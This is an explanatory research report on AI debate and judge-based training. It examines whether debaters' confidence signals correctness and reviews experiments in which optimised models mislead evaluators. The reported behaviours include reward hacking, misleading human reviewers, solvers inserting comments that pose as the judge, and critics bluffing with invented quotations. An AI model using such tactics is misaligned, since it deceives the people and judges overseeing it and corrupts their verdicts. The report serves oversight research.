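The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from an interrogation game in *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026). Visitors to an Italian-language science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an invented crime, such as the theft of a university's banking passwords. One copy played the culprit and had permission to lie, while the other had to answer truthfully. Both had instructions to convince the player to shut off the other. Players could ask each copy up to four questions before choosing which to shut off, and they finished 415 games.

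Candussio and colleagues counted several features of the answers, using a list of 19 Italian hedging expressions such as *forse* ("perhaps").

| Feature | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Average length | 75.1 words | 70.7 words |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The deceptive agent's answers were thus 1.8 times as likely as the other agent's to contain a hedge (29.8 divided by 16.6), and 0.84 times as likely not to. If an answer is equally likely to have come from either agent, the chance that it came from the deceptive one is 64% if it contains a hedge and 46% if it doesn't. These ratios are close to the 2.2 and 0.85 from Sadi and colleagues' data on ordinary wrong answers. If a player asks both agents the same question and only one hedges, that agent is the deceptive one about 68% of the time, assuming they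 hedge independently.

Style was a good cue to which agent was deceptive, but players relied on it too little. They identified the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time, while a logistic regression that used only length, hedges, question marks and ellipses did so 75.6% of the time. Simply choosing the agent that wrote fewer words was right in 60.8% of games. Many players asked about facts such as timestamps or access logs, but they did no better than the rest.

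The regression learned its weights from games in which the culprit was known, an advantage a new judge wouldn't have. Candussio and colleagues tested it on games left out of the fitting, but those games used the same three stories and the same model. Its best single predictor was how often an agent answered with a question, which is partly a way of dodging and so not purely a matter of style.

The difference is probably smaller in a debate. The deceptive agent had something to hide from an interrogator, and hedging or asking a question back is a natural way to avoid a direct answer. A debater in the lease case is not interrogated and can choose which clause to discuss. The two agents also had different facts and instructions, so some of the difference in their wording may come from how the designers wrote the parts. In the password story, for example, the truthful agent had an embarrassing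 malfunction that it would admit only under pressure. Debaters usually get instructions that differ only in the assigned answer.

Other experiments with assigned sides haven't settled whether debaters sound better when given the correct answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right quiz answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, but its main analysis of wording compares AI persuaders with human ones.

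No 2025 or 2026 study found for this report counts hedges or rates fluency by side in AI debates with known answers, though one may exist. The results above don't support a confident guess about what such a study would find. The deceptive agents in the Italian game hedged more, which would be a reason to trust the more confident side, but the models arguing against their beliefs wrote more clearly, which would be a reason to distrust the more fluent side. Both patterns could appear in the same debate, since a speech can be easy to read and still hedge often.

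Researchers could start with existing transcripts. Michael and colleagues released a set that includes 154 debates between people and 87 between copies of GPT-4. If the honest debater sounded surer in 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for the human debates and 10 for the GPT-4 debates. That result would be barely distinguishable from chance in the first set and might not be distinguishable in the second. Having a current model write a few thousand new debates would be better.

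## How training against a judge can weaken, erase or reverse the signal

Even a careful count of hedges in debate transcripts would describe the debaters only as they were at the time. If developers then train those debaters on a judge's verdicts, how confident each side sounds will depend partly on what the judge rewards.

### From approval to polish

The process starts with a judge who gives some weight to style, as the human judges in the detective debates seemed to. A reward model can learn such a preference from its training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the writing style of the models that produced their training examples, though the average correlation for one reward model was only 0.08.

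When developers reward a model for the judge's approval, training makes higher-scoring drafts more likely, so the model can learn that tone matters without being told. Of 100 drafts about the lease, perhaps 50 are emphatic and only one quotes the amendment, so training rewards emphasis far more often than better evidence.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a trait more common. It studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any trait. Under light training, a trait spreads if outputs that have it earn more reward on average than outputs that don't. Under heavy training, the highest-scoring outputs matter most, so a trait that lowers the average reward can still spread if a few outputs with it score extremely well. Best-of-N sampling also amplifies traits that are over-represented among the highest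 scores. In this analysis, the bias comes from the reward, and optimisation only amplifies it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model learns that longer answers score higher, whether or not they are more accurate. The closest example for expressed confidence is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which a model was trained on its own ratings of its moral arguments. The model moved from exploring a dilemma to giving a firm verdict, and words such as "must" had the strongest link with reward. Bullet points also became more common, though the reward slightly disfavoured them, so a change in style during training doesn't prove that the judge rewarded it.

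A model can also win approval without making its answers more polished. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own approval of its maths answers, and the wrong answers that fooled it became shorter on average. A judge who corrects for style may therefore still accept plausible mistakes.

### Three things that can happen to the cue

Suppose raters score how sure each speech sounds from 0 to 100. Before training, honest debaters average 40 and dishonest ones 35, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The honest debater sounds surer in 64% of debates. The table shows how different kinds of added polish would change that figure.

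| Points that training adds | Honest average | Dishonest average | Honest debater sounds surer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | 64% |
| Exactly 20 to every speech | 60 | 55 | 64% |
| 20 on average, but unevenly (standard deviation 10) | 60 | 55 | 60% |
| Enough to bring every speech to 100 | 100 | 100 | 50%, counting ties as half |
| 10 to honest speeches, 20 to dishonest ones | 50 | 55 | 36% |

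If training adds the same amount of polish to every speech, the difference between any two speeches stays the same, so a judge comparing them loses no information. A consultancy judge, who hears only one speech, would still be misled, because a confidence score of 55 would once have been unusually high and is now average for a dishonest consultant. Training weakens the comparison when some speeches gain more polish than others for reasons unrelated to correctness.

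A trait stops being a signal of correctness when every speech shows it equally. Training can cause this even if the judge doesn't care about the trait. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a model started with a bias in about 19% of its responses, and those responses also tended to be better. Annotators had no preference for the bias, yet training raised its frequency to 100%. After that, the bias could no longer help identify better responses, because every response had it.

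The signal reverses only if wrong arguments gain more polish than correct ones, by enough to overcome any initial gap. The model must also be able to treat the two differently. A cue such as having little to quote may be enough for this, even if the model can't identify the correct answer. If it can't distinguish them at all, it will learn one general level of polish and apply it to both.

Help with writing has narrowed the differences between writers in job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied a tool that writes cover letters tailored to each job, which the online labour platform Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Workers whose earlier letters had been less tailored gained most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 51.8%, and the correlation between tailoring and getting a job offer became negative.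 Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores instead.

Callbacks measure how much employers relied on the letters, not how good the workers were, so these figures don't directly show that the letters lost validity. *Labor market signals* (2026) gives some evidence that they did. It reports that AI help improved the letters of lower-quality applicants most in its field experiments, and it concludes that letters became less informative.

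### Which arguments gain most from style

A wrong argument may gain more from polish simply because the judge is less sure about it. Suppose the judge approves an argument with probability *p*, and

log-odds of approval = content + *w* × style,

where *w* is the weight the judge gives to style. The gain in approval from a little more style is then *w* × *p*(1 − *p*) per unit. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes certain either way.

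| Argument | Approval now | Gain per unit for a small increase in style | Approval after one full unit, if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and well supported | 90% | 0.09*w* | 96% |
| Wrong but plausible | 50% | 0.25*w* | 73% |
| Wrong and hopeless | 2% | 0.02*w* | 5% |

Polish raises approval of the plausible wrong argument almost three times as much as approval of the correct one, which is already near its maximum. If polish takes effort or extra words, training may stop adding it to the correct argument long before it stops adding it to the wrong one. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the same factor and shows that a model learns most from questions it gets right about half the time.

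The hopeless argument gains even less than the correct one. By the formula, six units of style would raise its approval to 89%, but the first few raise it so little that gradual training may never reach six. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result in a simplified model of training, where outputs that score below the model's starting average generally don't become more likely. A judge can therefore overrate a terrible argument somewhat without doing much harm, as long as the argument's score stays below that average.

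Reversal isn't inevitable, because the wrong argument gains more only if its approval rate is closer to 50% than the correct argument's. If a judge approves 70% of correct arguments and 5% of wrong ones, the correct ones gain 0.21*w* and the wrong ones about 0.05*w*. Training could then make confidence a better sign of correctness. A judge who is good at rejecting false content therefore also has some protection against style.

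This asymmetry applies when the judge approves or rejects each argument separately, as in consultancy, but disappears in a debate with one winner. If the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, the dishonest one has a 10% chance, and both gain 0.09*w* from a little more style. Any difference must then come from what else each debater could do. With a limit of 150 words, the honest debater may do better by quoting the amendment than by adding an emphatic sentence, while its opponent may have nothing better to add.

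### How filtering by approval reverses a cue

A cue can also reverse in the training data before the model has changed how it writes. Suppose developers collect 100 correct arguments and 100 wrong ones, and 70 of the correct arguments and 30 of the wrong ones have strong content. Half of the strong arguments and half of the weak ones in each group are polished, so polish is no evidence of correctness. The judge accepts any argument that is strong or polished, and the developers keep only the arguments it accepts.

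| | Strong and polished | Strong and plain | Weak and polished | Weak and plain (rejected) | Polished share of accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 50 of 85 (59%) |
| Wrong | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 50 of 65 (77%) |

Among the accepted arguments, 70% of the plain ones are correct, compared with 50% of the polished ones. Polish is now evidence that an argument is wrong, because wrong arguments more often needed it to get accepted. Statisticians call this kind of distortion Berkson's paradox.

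If developers train a model to imitate the accepted arguments, the result depends on whether the model can tell strong content from weak. If it can't, it will learn to polish about 67% of its arguments on either side, and polish will remain uninformative. If it can, it will learn to polish half of its strong arguments and all of its weak ones. With the same mix of content as before, it would polish 65% of its correct arguments and 85% of its wrong ones. If the two speeches in a debate are independent, the polished side would then be wrong in about 75% of debates where only one side was polished.

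Polish is equally common among strong arguments on both sides, so the reversed cue wouldn't help a judge who could recognise strong content. It would help only a judge who can't assess the content, and that judge probably still treats polish as a good sign.

In this example, training also makes the judge's approval useless as a guide to correctness. At first the judge accepts 85% of correct arguments and 65% of wrong ones. After training, every argument is either strong or polished, so the judge accepts them all. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows why the gap between those two rates matters when a model chooses its own answers. In the paper's mathematical model, correct answers gradually replace wrong ones as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often, they replace the correct ones, and if the rates are equal, the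 mix has no systematic trend. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a model on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards.

A judge can therefore start out good enough to improve the model and lose that ability as the model learns to produce answers the judge accepts. In Zhou's experiment, the gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 0.313 to 0.059 while the model's accuracy stayed flat.

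### Higher stakes and muddled information

Debaters can also differ in how easily they adjust their tone. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses signals from people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can exaggerate. As the incentive to exaggerate rises, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action, so an observer can't tell a debater who is naturally sure from one who is good at sounding sure.

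A later paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, uses a simple version in which

observed signal = natural action + *m* × weight × gaming ability.

The weight is how strongly the judge responds to the signal, and *m* represents how easy the signal is to manipulate or how much is at stake. The table applies this to tone, assuming that *m* is 1 and that natural confidence and gaming ability vary by the same amount. It shows the correlation between how sure debaters sound and how sure they would naturally sound.

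| Judge's weight on tone | Gaming ability unrelated to natural confidence | Gaming ability higher where natural confidence is lower (correlation −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.19 |

Natural confidence is only a weak sign of correctness, so a debate judge starts with a signal much smaller than 1. If gaming ability is unrelated to correctness, that signal shrinks in the proportions shown in the middle column.

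The signal reverses at the end of the last column because the debaters with the least natural confidence are also the best at faking it. Frankel and Kartik consider this pattern plausible for fake product reviews, since sellers who are willing to buy them may also cut corners on quality. The pattern is less obvious for AI debates in which one model writes both speeches, because the ability to game the judge then hardly varies.

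A judge who keeps re-estimating how much weight to give the signal, using debates with known answers, has some protection. In Frankel and Kartik's model, there is always a positive weight that matches the data that results from using it. At that weight, the signal is still positively correlated with correctness, though less strongly than before anyone exaggerated. A judge who keeps using a weight measured before training is most at risk.

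Higher stakes can make a signal more informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian students, compared results on the same standardised test when it was a low-stakes school assessment and when it decided university admission. With admission at stake, the gap between richer and poorer students widened, as expected if richer students prepared more. But the scores also predicted college performance better, apparently because preparation reflected something that mattered there too. Training against a judge could likewise make polish a better sign of correctness if debaters who understood a document better were also better at writing firmly about it.

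### The place of Goodhart's law

These are all cases of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

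*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished, and each could affect tone. In the causal version, a debater sounds sure because it knows the answer, but training it to sound sure doesn't make it more knowledgeable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better. In the regressional version, the judge's approval is an imperfect measure of correctness, so the arguments with the highest approval include some that were approved partly for their style.

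The extremal version occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond its tested range. A likelihood ratio measured on mildly confident speeches may be meaningless once every speech expresses complete certainty. The adversarial version requires a model that deliberately manipulates the judge, for instance by writing most confidently when its case is weakest.

The signal can also reverse, which goes further than the collapse Goodhart described. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studied when this happens in a simple model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, strong selection does little harm. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For a judge, the arguments with the highest approval would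 then be worse than those slightly below them. This could happen if a few writing styles raised approval enormously, and heavy best-of-N selection would be likely to find those styles.

### An opponent can make overclaiming costly again

Supporters of debate reply that an opponent can expose exaggeration, a check that is missing when a model is trained on approval of single answers. If the judge penalises exaggeration once it is exposed, training on those verdicts would discourage false confidence.

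People do seem to penalise exposed overconfidence. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In an example described by the British Psychological Society, people found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible, but preferred the other after learning that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people rely on a witness's confidence when they know nothing else, but override it once they see whether it was justified.

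The more a dishonest debater gains by sounding certain, the more often the judge must catch its false claims for training to discourage it. Suppose the debater wins 40% of debates when it hedges. When it sounds certain, it wins 50% if the judge misses that its claim is false, but only 10% if the judge notices. Sounding certain then wins more debates than hedging only if the judge notices in fewer than 25% of them. If the opponent refutes the claim in 40% of debates and the judge recognises half of those refutations, the judge notices in 20% of debates. The debater then wins 42% of the time by sounding certain, so training still favours it. If the judge recognises three quarters of the refutations, that figure falls to 38%, and hedging becomes the better choice.

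The judge therefore has to recognise when an objection really defeats a claim. In the lease case, the honest debater quotes the amendment, and the judge must see that it lifts the ban for the upper floor. The judge must also remember that the other side claimed that nothing later in the document changed clause 9, and see that this confident claim was wrong on the point in dispute. The judge can do this without reading the whole lease, which is the main attraction of debate. Zhou's judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, but a debate judge often can't work out its own answer and has to depend on the opponent.

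If the judge can't tell a sound objection from an empty one, a dishonest debater can accuse the honest one of overclaiming and do just as much damage. Both sides then face the same penalty for sounding sure, so the judge can't use tone to tell them apart. Small mistakes can also mislead the judge. The witnesses' error in the car accident case had nothing to do with the accident, yet it changed whom people believed. A dishonest debater could do the same by pointing out a wrong clause number in a confident speech that is otherwise correct, so the judge has to recognise which errors bear on the answer.

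The honest debater also has to find the false claim and show it to the judge, which it can't do if the error is somewhere among 200 plausible calculations. Economic theory gives another reason not to assume that an opponent will help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that, under some conditions, rival senders push each other to reveal more when they lose something by concealing or falsifying information. But when they instead lose something by disclosing verifiable information, each may reveal less because the other is there, and the receiver can end up worse off than with one sender. Debaters whose quotations count against a tight word limit are closer to the second case.

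## What happened when models were optimised to persuade judges

Between 2024 and 2026, several teams made models better at winning a judge's approval, either by keeping the most persuasive of many drafts or by training the model itself. They all used known answers to measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts or of the model's own answers. Their evidence on style is more limited, and much of it is what the researchers noticed while reading transcripts.

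### Keeping the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues used models from 2023 without training them. They made debaters and consultants more persuasive through best-of-N, sampling up to 32 drafts of an argument and keeping the one GPT-4-Turbo predicted a judge would prefer. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo had no access to the story.

In consultancy, selecting from more drafts raised approval more for consultants with the wrong answer than for those with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. With 16 drafts, AI judges were right only 54% of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

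In debates, the same method had the opposite effect. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it had the correct answer, and the more accurate the judge became. This also held for judges whose preferences hadn't guided the choice of drafts. But the best predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was which language model wrote its speeches, so part of the trend comes from differences between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models rather than from selection.

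Khan and colleagues also took the majority of several verdicts from the same judge. This raised accuracy by 4 points in debate and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random errors, so the judge's mistakes in consultancy were probably mostly systematic, the kind that optimisation can exploit.

The evidence on style consists of counts. Within each language model, the versions optimised for persuasion used more quotations that matched the story. Stronger debaters also preferred longer quotations and invented fewer of them. Speeches would probably have grown longer too if Khan and colleagues hadn't capped their length, because debaters told to write 300 words beat those told to write 100. With the cap in place, using better evidence was one of the main remaining ways to win. The counts combine speeches for correct and wrong answers, and nobody scored how sure the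 speeches sounded.

### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models and had people judge their output. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote Python programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests.

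For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs people accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
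|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong outputs using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed. In the first row, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, although with 250 questions the margin of error is at least 6 points.

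Wen and colleagues report that training changed the models' style in opposite ways on the two tasks. Before training, the passage model often argued badly for wrong answers, sometimes defending one option and then choosing the other. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent, its fallacies were harder to spot, and its invented evidence was more convincing. On the programming task, the code became harder to read. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions, the named blocks that divide code into manageable parts, and more tangled logic. Evaluators couldn't follow them, so they relied on simple tests, which the programs often passed.

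A judge who trusted whatever read well would have been more likely to be misled by the trained passage model. With the programs, trusting readability might have protected the judge, depending on how readable the correct programs were.

### The dispute over that experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), that the training set-up was unrealistic. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models weren't given the passages. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, the model could learn little except how to sound plausible.

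Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They also ran the newer model with the shortened passages and without showing the passage to the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but approval no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the only reason for the reward hacking.

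The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, so the programs may have been hard to read for a reason unrelated to fooling people. They didn't rerun the programming task or the human evaluations.

In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that shortening text is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read long documents. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

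The human results still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. They are good evidence of what can happen when a reward can't depend on correctness, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the critique's run, the same kind of reward improved accuracy when the model had enough information to be right.

### Training debaters through self-play

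In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't see. For each turn, they sampled two speeches for the same side, estimated how confident in that side each would leave the judge, and trained the model to make the more persuasive speech more likely. They trained a separate model, the consultant, in the same way but to argue without an opponent.

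Arnesen and colleagues used a judge they had fine-tuned from GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, before any consultant had been trained to persuade it. They point out that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the cases are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of correct cases and 87% of wrong ones is right only 54% of the time, so the judge's tendency to agree may explain much of the poor results in consultancy.

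Self-play made Arnesen and colleagues' debater more persuasive. The final version won 82.5% of debates against the version they started with, which they had already fine-tuned on existing debate transcripts. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, even though the judge never saw the right answers and nobody rewarded the debaters for helping it. The consultant's approval rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

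In this experiment, the judge gained mainly from having evidence for both answers, and little of debate's benefit came from rebuttal. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. Reading a consultant for each answer separately and averaging the verdicts raised this to 72%, and reading both together raised it to 75%. Debate, where each side could respond to the other, reached 77%. Debates with no chance to respond were just as accurate as those with two turns.

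Training changed how the models used evidence. The debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training. The consultant used 70% fewer quotations, though that estimate is noisy, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. The debaters' success also carried over to another judge. Their win rates with the original judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates before an untrained GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants seem to have learned things that worked on the original judge in particular.

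Arnesen and colleagues print part of a debate between two copies of the fully trained model about why a family was travelling through space. One side opened by calling the missionary motive "explicitly stated", and the other used the same two words for the financial motive. Each then accused its opponent of misinterpreting a character. Confidence would have given a judge almost no help in choosing between them. The study didn't measure tone, though, and we can't tell from one transcript whether this was typical or whether training caused it.

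### Reinforcement learning with and without a critic

The debaters in the earlier experiments had to argue for assigned answers, but Kenton and colleagues let a solver model find its own answers to competition-style maths problems. The solver was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

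In the baseline, the judge read the solution and voted on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes saying it was. In the debate version, a critic, which was the same model with different instructions, read the solution and wrote a short response before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes the solver lost. The solver and critic learned at the same time. Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained the solver on them directly.

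To track whether the judge could still tell correct solutions from wrong ones, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It compares the judge's verdicts with the truth using four counts: correct solutions accepted (*a*), wrong solutions accepted (*b*), correct solutions rejected (*c*) and wrong solutions rejected (*d*). The formula is

(*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

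A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one who is always wrong scores −1. The invented example below shows why this score is more useful than plain accuracy. It has 1,000 solutions, 700 of them correct at both stages.

| Stage | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Overall approval | Judge's accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
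| Early | 600 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 69% | 81% | 0.55 |
| Late | 690 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 96% | 72% | 0.20 |

A judge who accepted everything would be right 70% of the time, so the judge's accuracy at the late stage is less impressive than it looks. The correlation shows that the verdicts have lost most of their value. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this correlation during training.

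Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. Approval kept rising, while the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the solver trained on the true answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap.

The 2-point difference is small, and the calculation behind it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates its certainty. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers can't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop.

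### How the solver and critic changed

Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language, take unexplained shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

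Nearly every solution came to contain comments posing as the judge, so of all the cues in these experiments, these comments come closest to being useless for telling correct solutions from wrong ones. But posing as the judge is a form of manipulation, and it provides little evidence about expressed confidence. Kenton and colleagues describe the authoritative language but don't count how often it appears or compare its frequency in correct and wrong solutions.

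With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts but developed the other habits less. The critic changed more. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, although it was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions. A concession was probably a useful sign that the solution was right, so training may have removed a valid cue. Instead of conceding, the critic raised a mixture of sound objections to skipped steps and quibbles about the wording of the problem, which rarely won most of the votes.

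In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. With a 150-word limit, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up.

The critic argued more boldly when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and used capitals and bold type for emphasis. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations.

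Even so, the weak judge told right answers from wrong ones better with a critic than without one, and better still when the solver could reply. The solver was also least accurate without a critic and most accurate when it could reply. More emphatic speeches coincided with better verdicts, perhaps because the replies drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

A side experiment helps to explain what protected the judge. With no critic, the judge chose between two solutions from the same solver, and the solver learned to exploit this judge faster than in the baseline. If both solutions reach the same answer, they differ mainly in reasoning and presentation, so comparing them side by side can reward polish even more directly. The consultants Arnesen and colleagues placed side by side argued for opposite answers, so the judge could also compare the answers themselves.

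Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to recognise correct solutions well but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, so knowing which side is right doesn't automatically make a model persuasive.

### A critic that condemned correct work

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that used a similar game but had a less encouraging result. It used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on an easier set of maths problems that the model had already largely mastered. The solver became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic condemned solutions in harsh, emotive terms whether or not they were correct. In the version where it spoke twice, it learned to praise a solution in its first turn and attack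 it in its second.

The critic's certainty was a poor indicator of whether a solution was wrong, but the judge kept relying on it. That is enough to make verdicts worse, even if the critic doesn't sound surest when it is wrong.

Rad and colleagues showed that training favours correct answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones, so a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right just 48% of the time, but a correct solution still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Anyone who used this judge to decide which answers to trust would do badly, even though the answers were improving.

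### Best-of-N with a critic and a reply

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization*, a 2026 report by Gould and colleagues, again used selection among drafts, but with much newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Weaker open-weight judges scored the results. The researchers could optimise the solver and the critic separately by giving more weight to high-scoring drafts. They used programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean, with 28 questions in the main experiment.

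Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on the programming problems accuracy fell as approval rose. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Adding a reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Optimising the critic made almost no difference, though with so few questions the experiment could have missed a small effect.

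Arcadia Alignment's instructions forbade both the critic and the solver's reply from hedging or conceding. This removed most of the information that their expressed confidence might have carried, even before any optimisation. A critic that must always argue that a solution is wrong will sound much the same whether or not it has found a mistake.

The critics still showed hesitation because they couldn't reason privately before writing. They sometimes announced a flaw, worked through it and found there was none. By the time such a critic reached a real flaw, its false starts had made the judge suspicious. The critic was right about the solution but sounded unreliable, much like the honest debater in the lease case.

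One pair of critiques shows how much a definite claim can affect a program's chance of acceptance. The program used a guessed formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Both critiques said the formula was probably wrong. The weaker one tested small cases, found that the formula matched each time, and left the program with a 59% chance of acceptance. The stronger one claimed to have a counterexample in which the formula gave 6 instead of 4, and the chance fell to zero.

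The correct value in that case is 5. The first move reaches one of the two outer points, and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The stronger critique led the judge to the right verdict, that the formula was wrong, but its decisive calculation was also wrong. The weaker critique had calculated 6 for the same case and so missed the formula's error. The judge seems to have responded to a specific, confident claim that it hadn't checked.

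### Why the results differ

Optimisation is most likely to reward persuasion when a model has little room to become more accurate. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, most of the passages no longer contained the answer, and in the concurrent maths experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems. But accuracy can also fall when a model has room to improve. Without a critic, the solver trained by Kenton and colleagues began to lose accuracy after reaching 72.6%, although it could reach 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

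In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues, software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could win by finding better ones. The weakened judge in the maths experiment had no such help and believed quotations the critic had made up. The favourable results in reading comprehension may therefore depend on evidence the judge can check, which many disputes don't offer.

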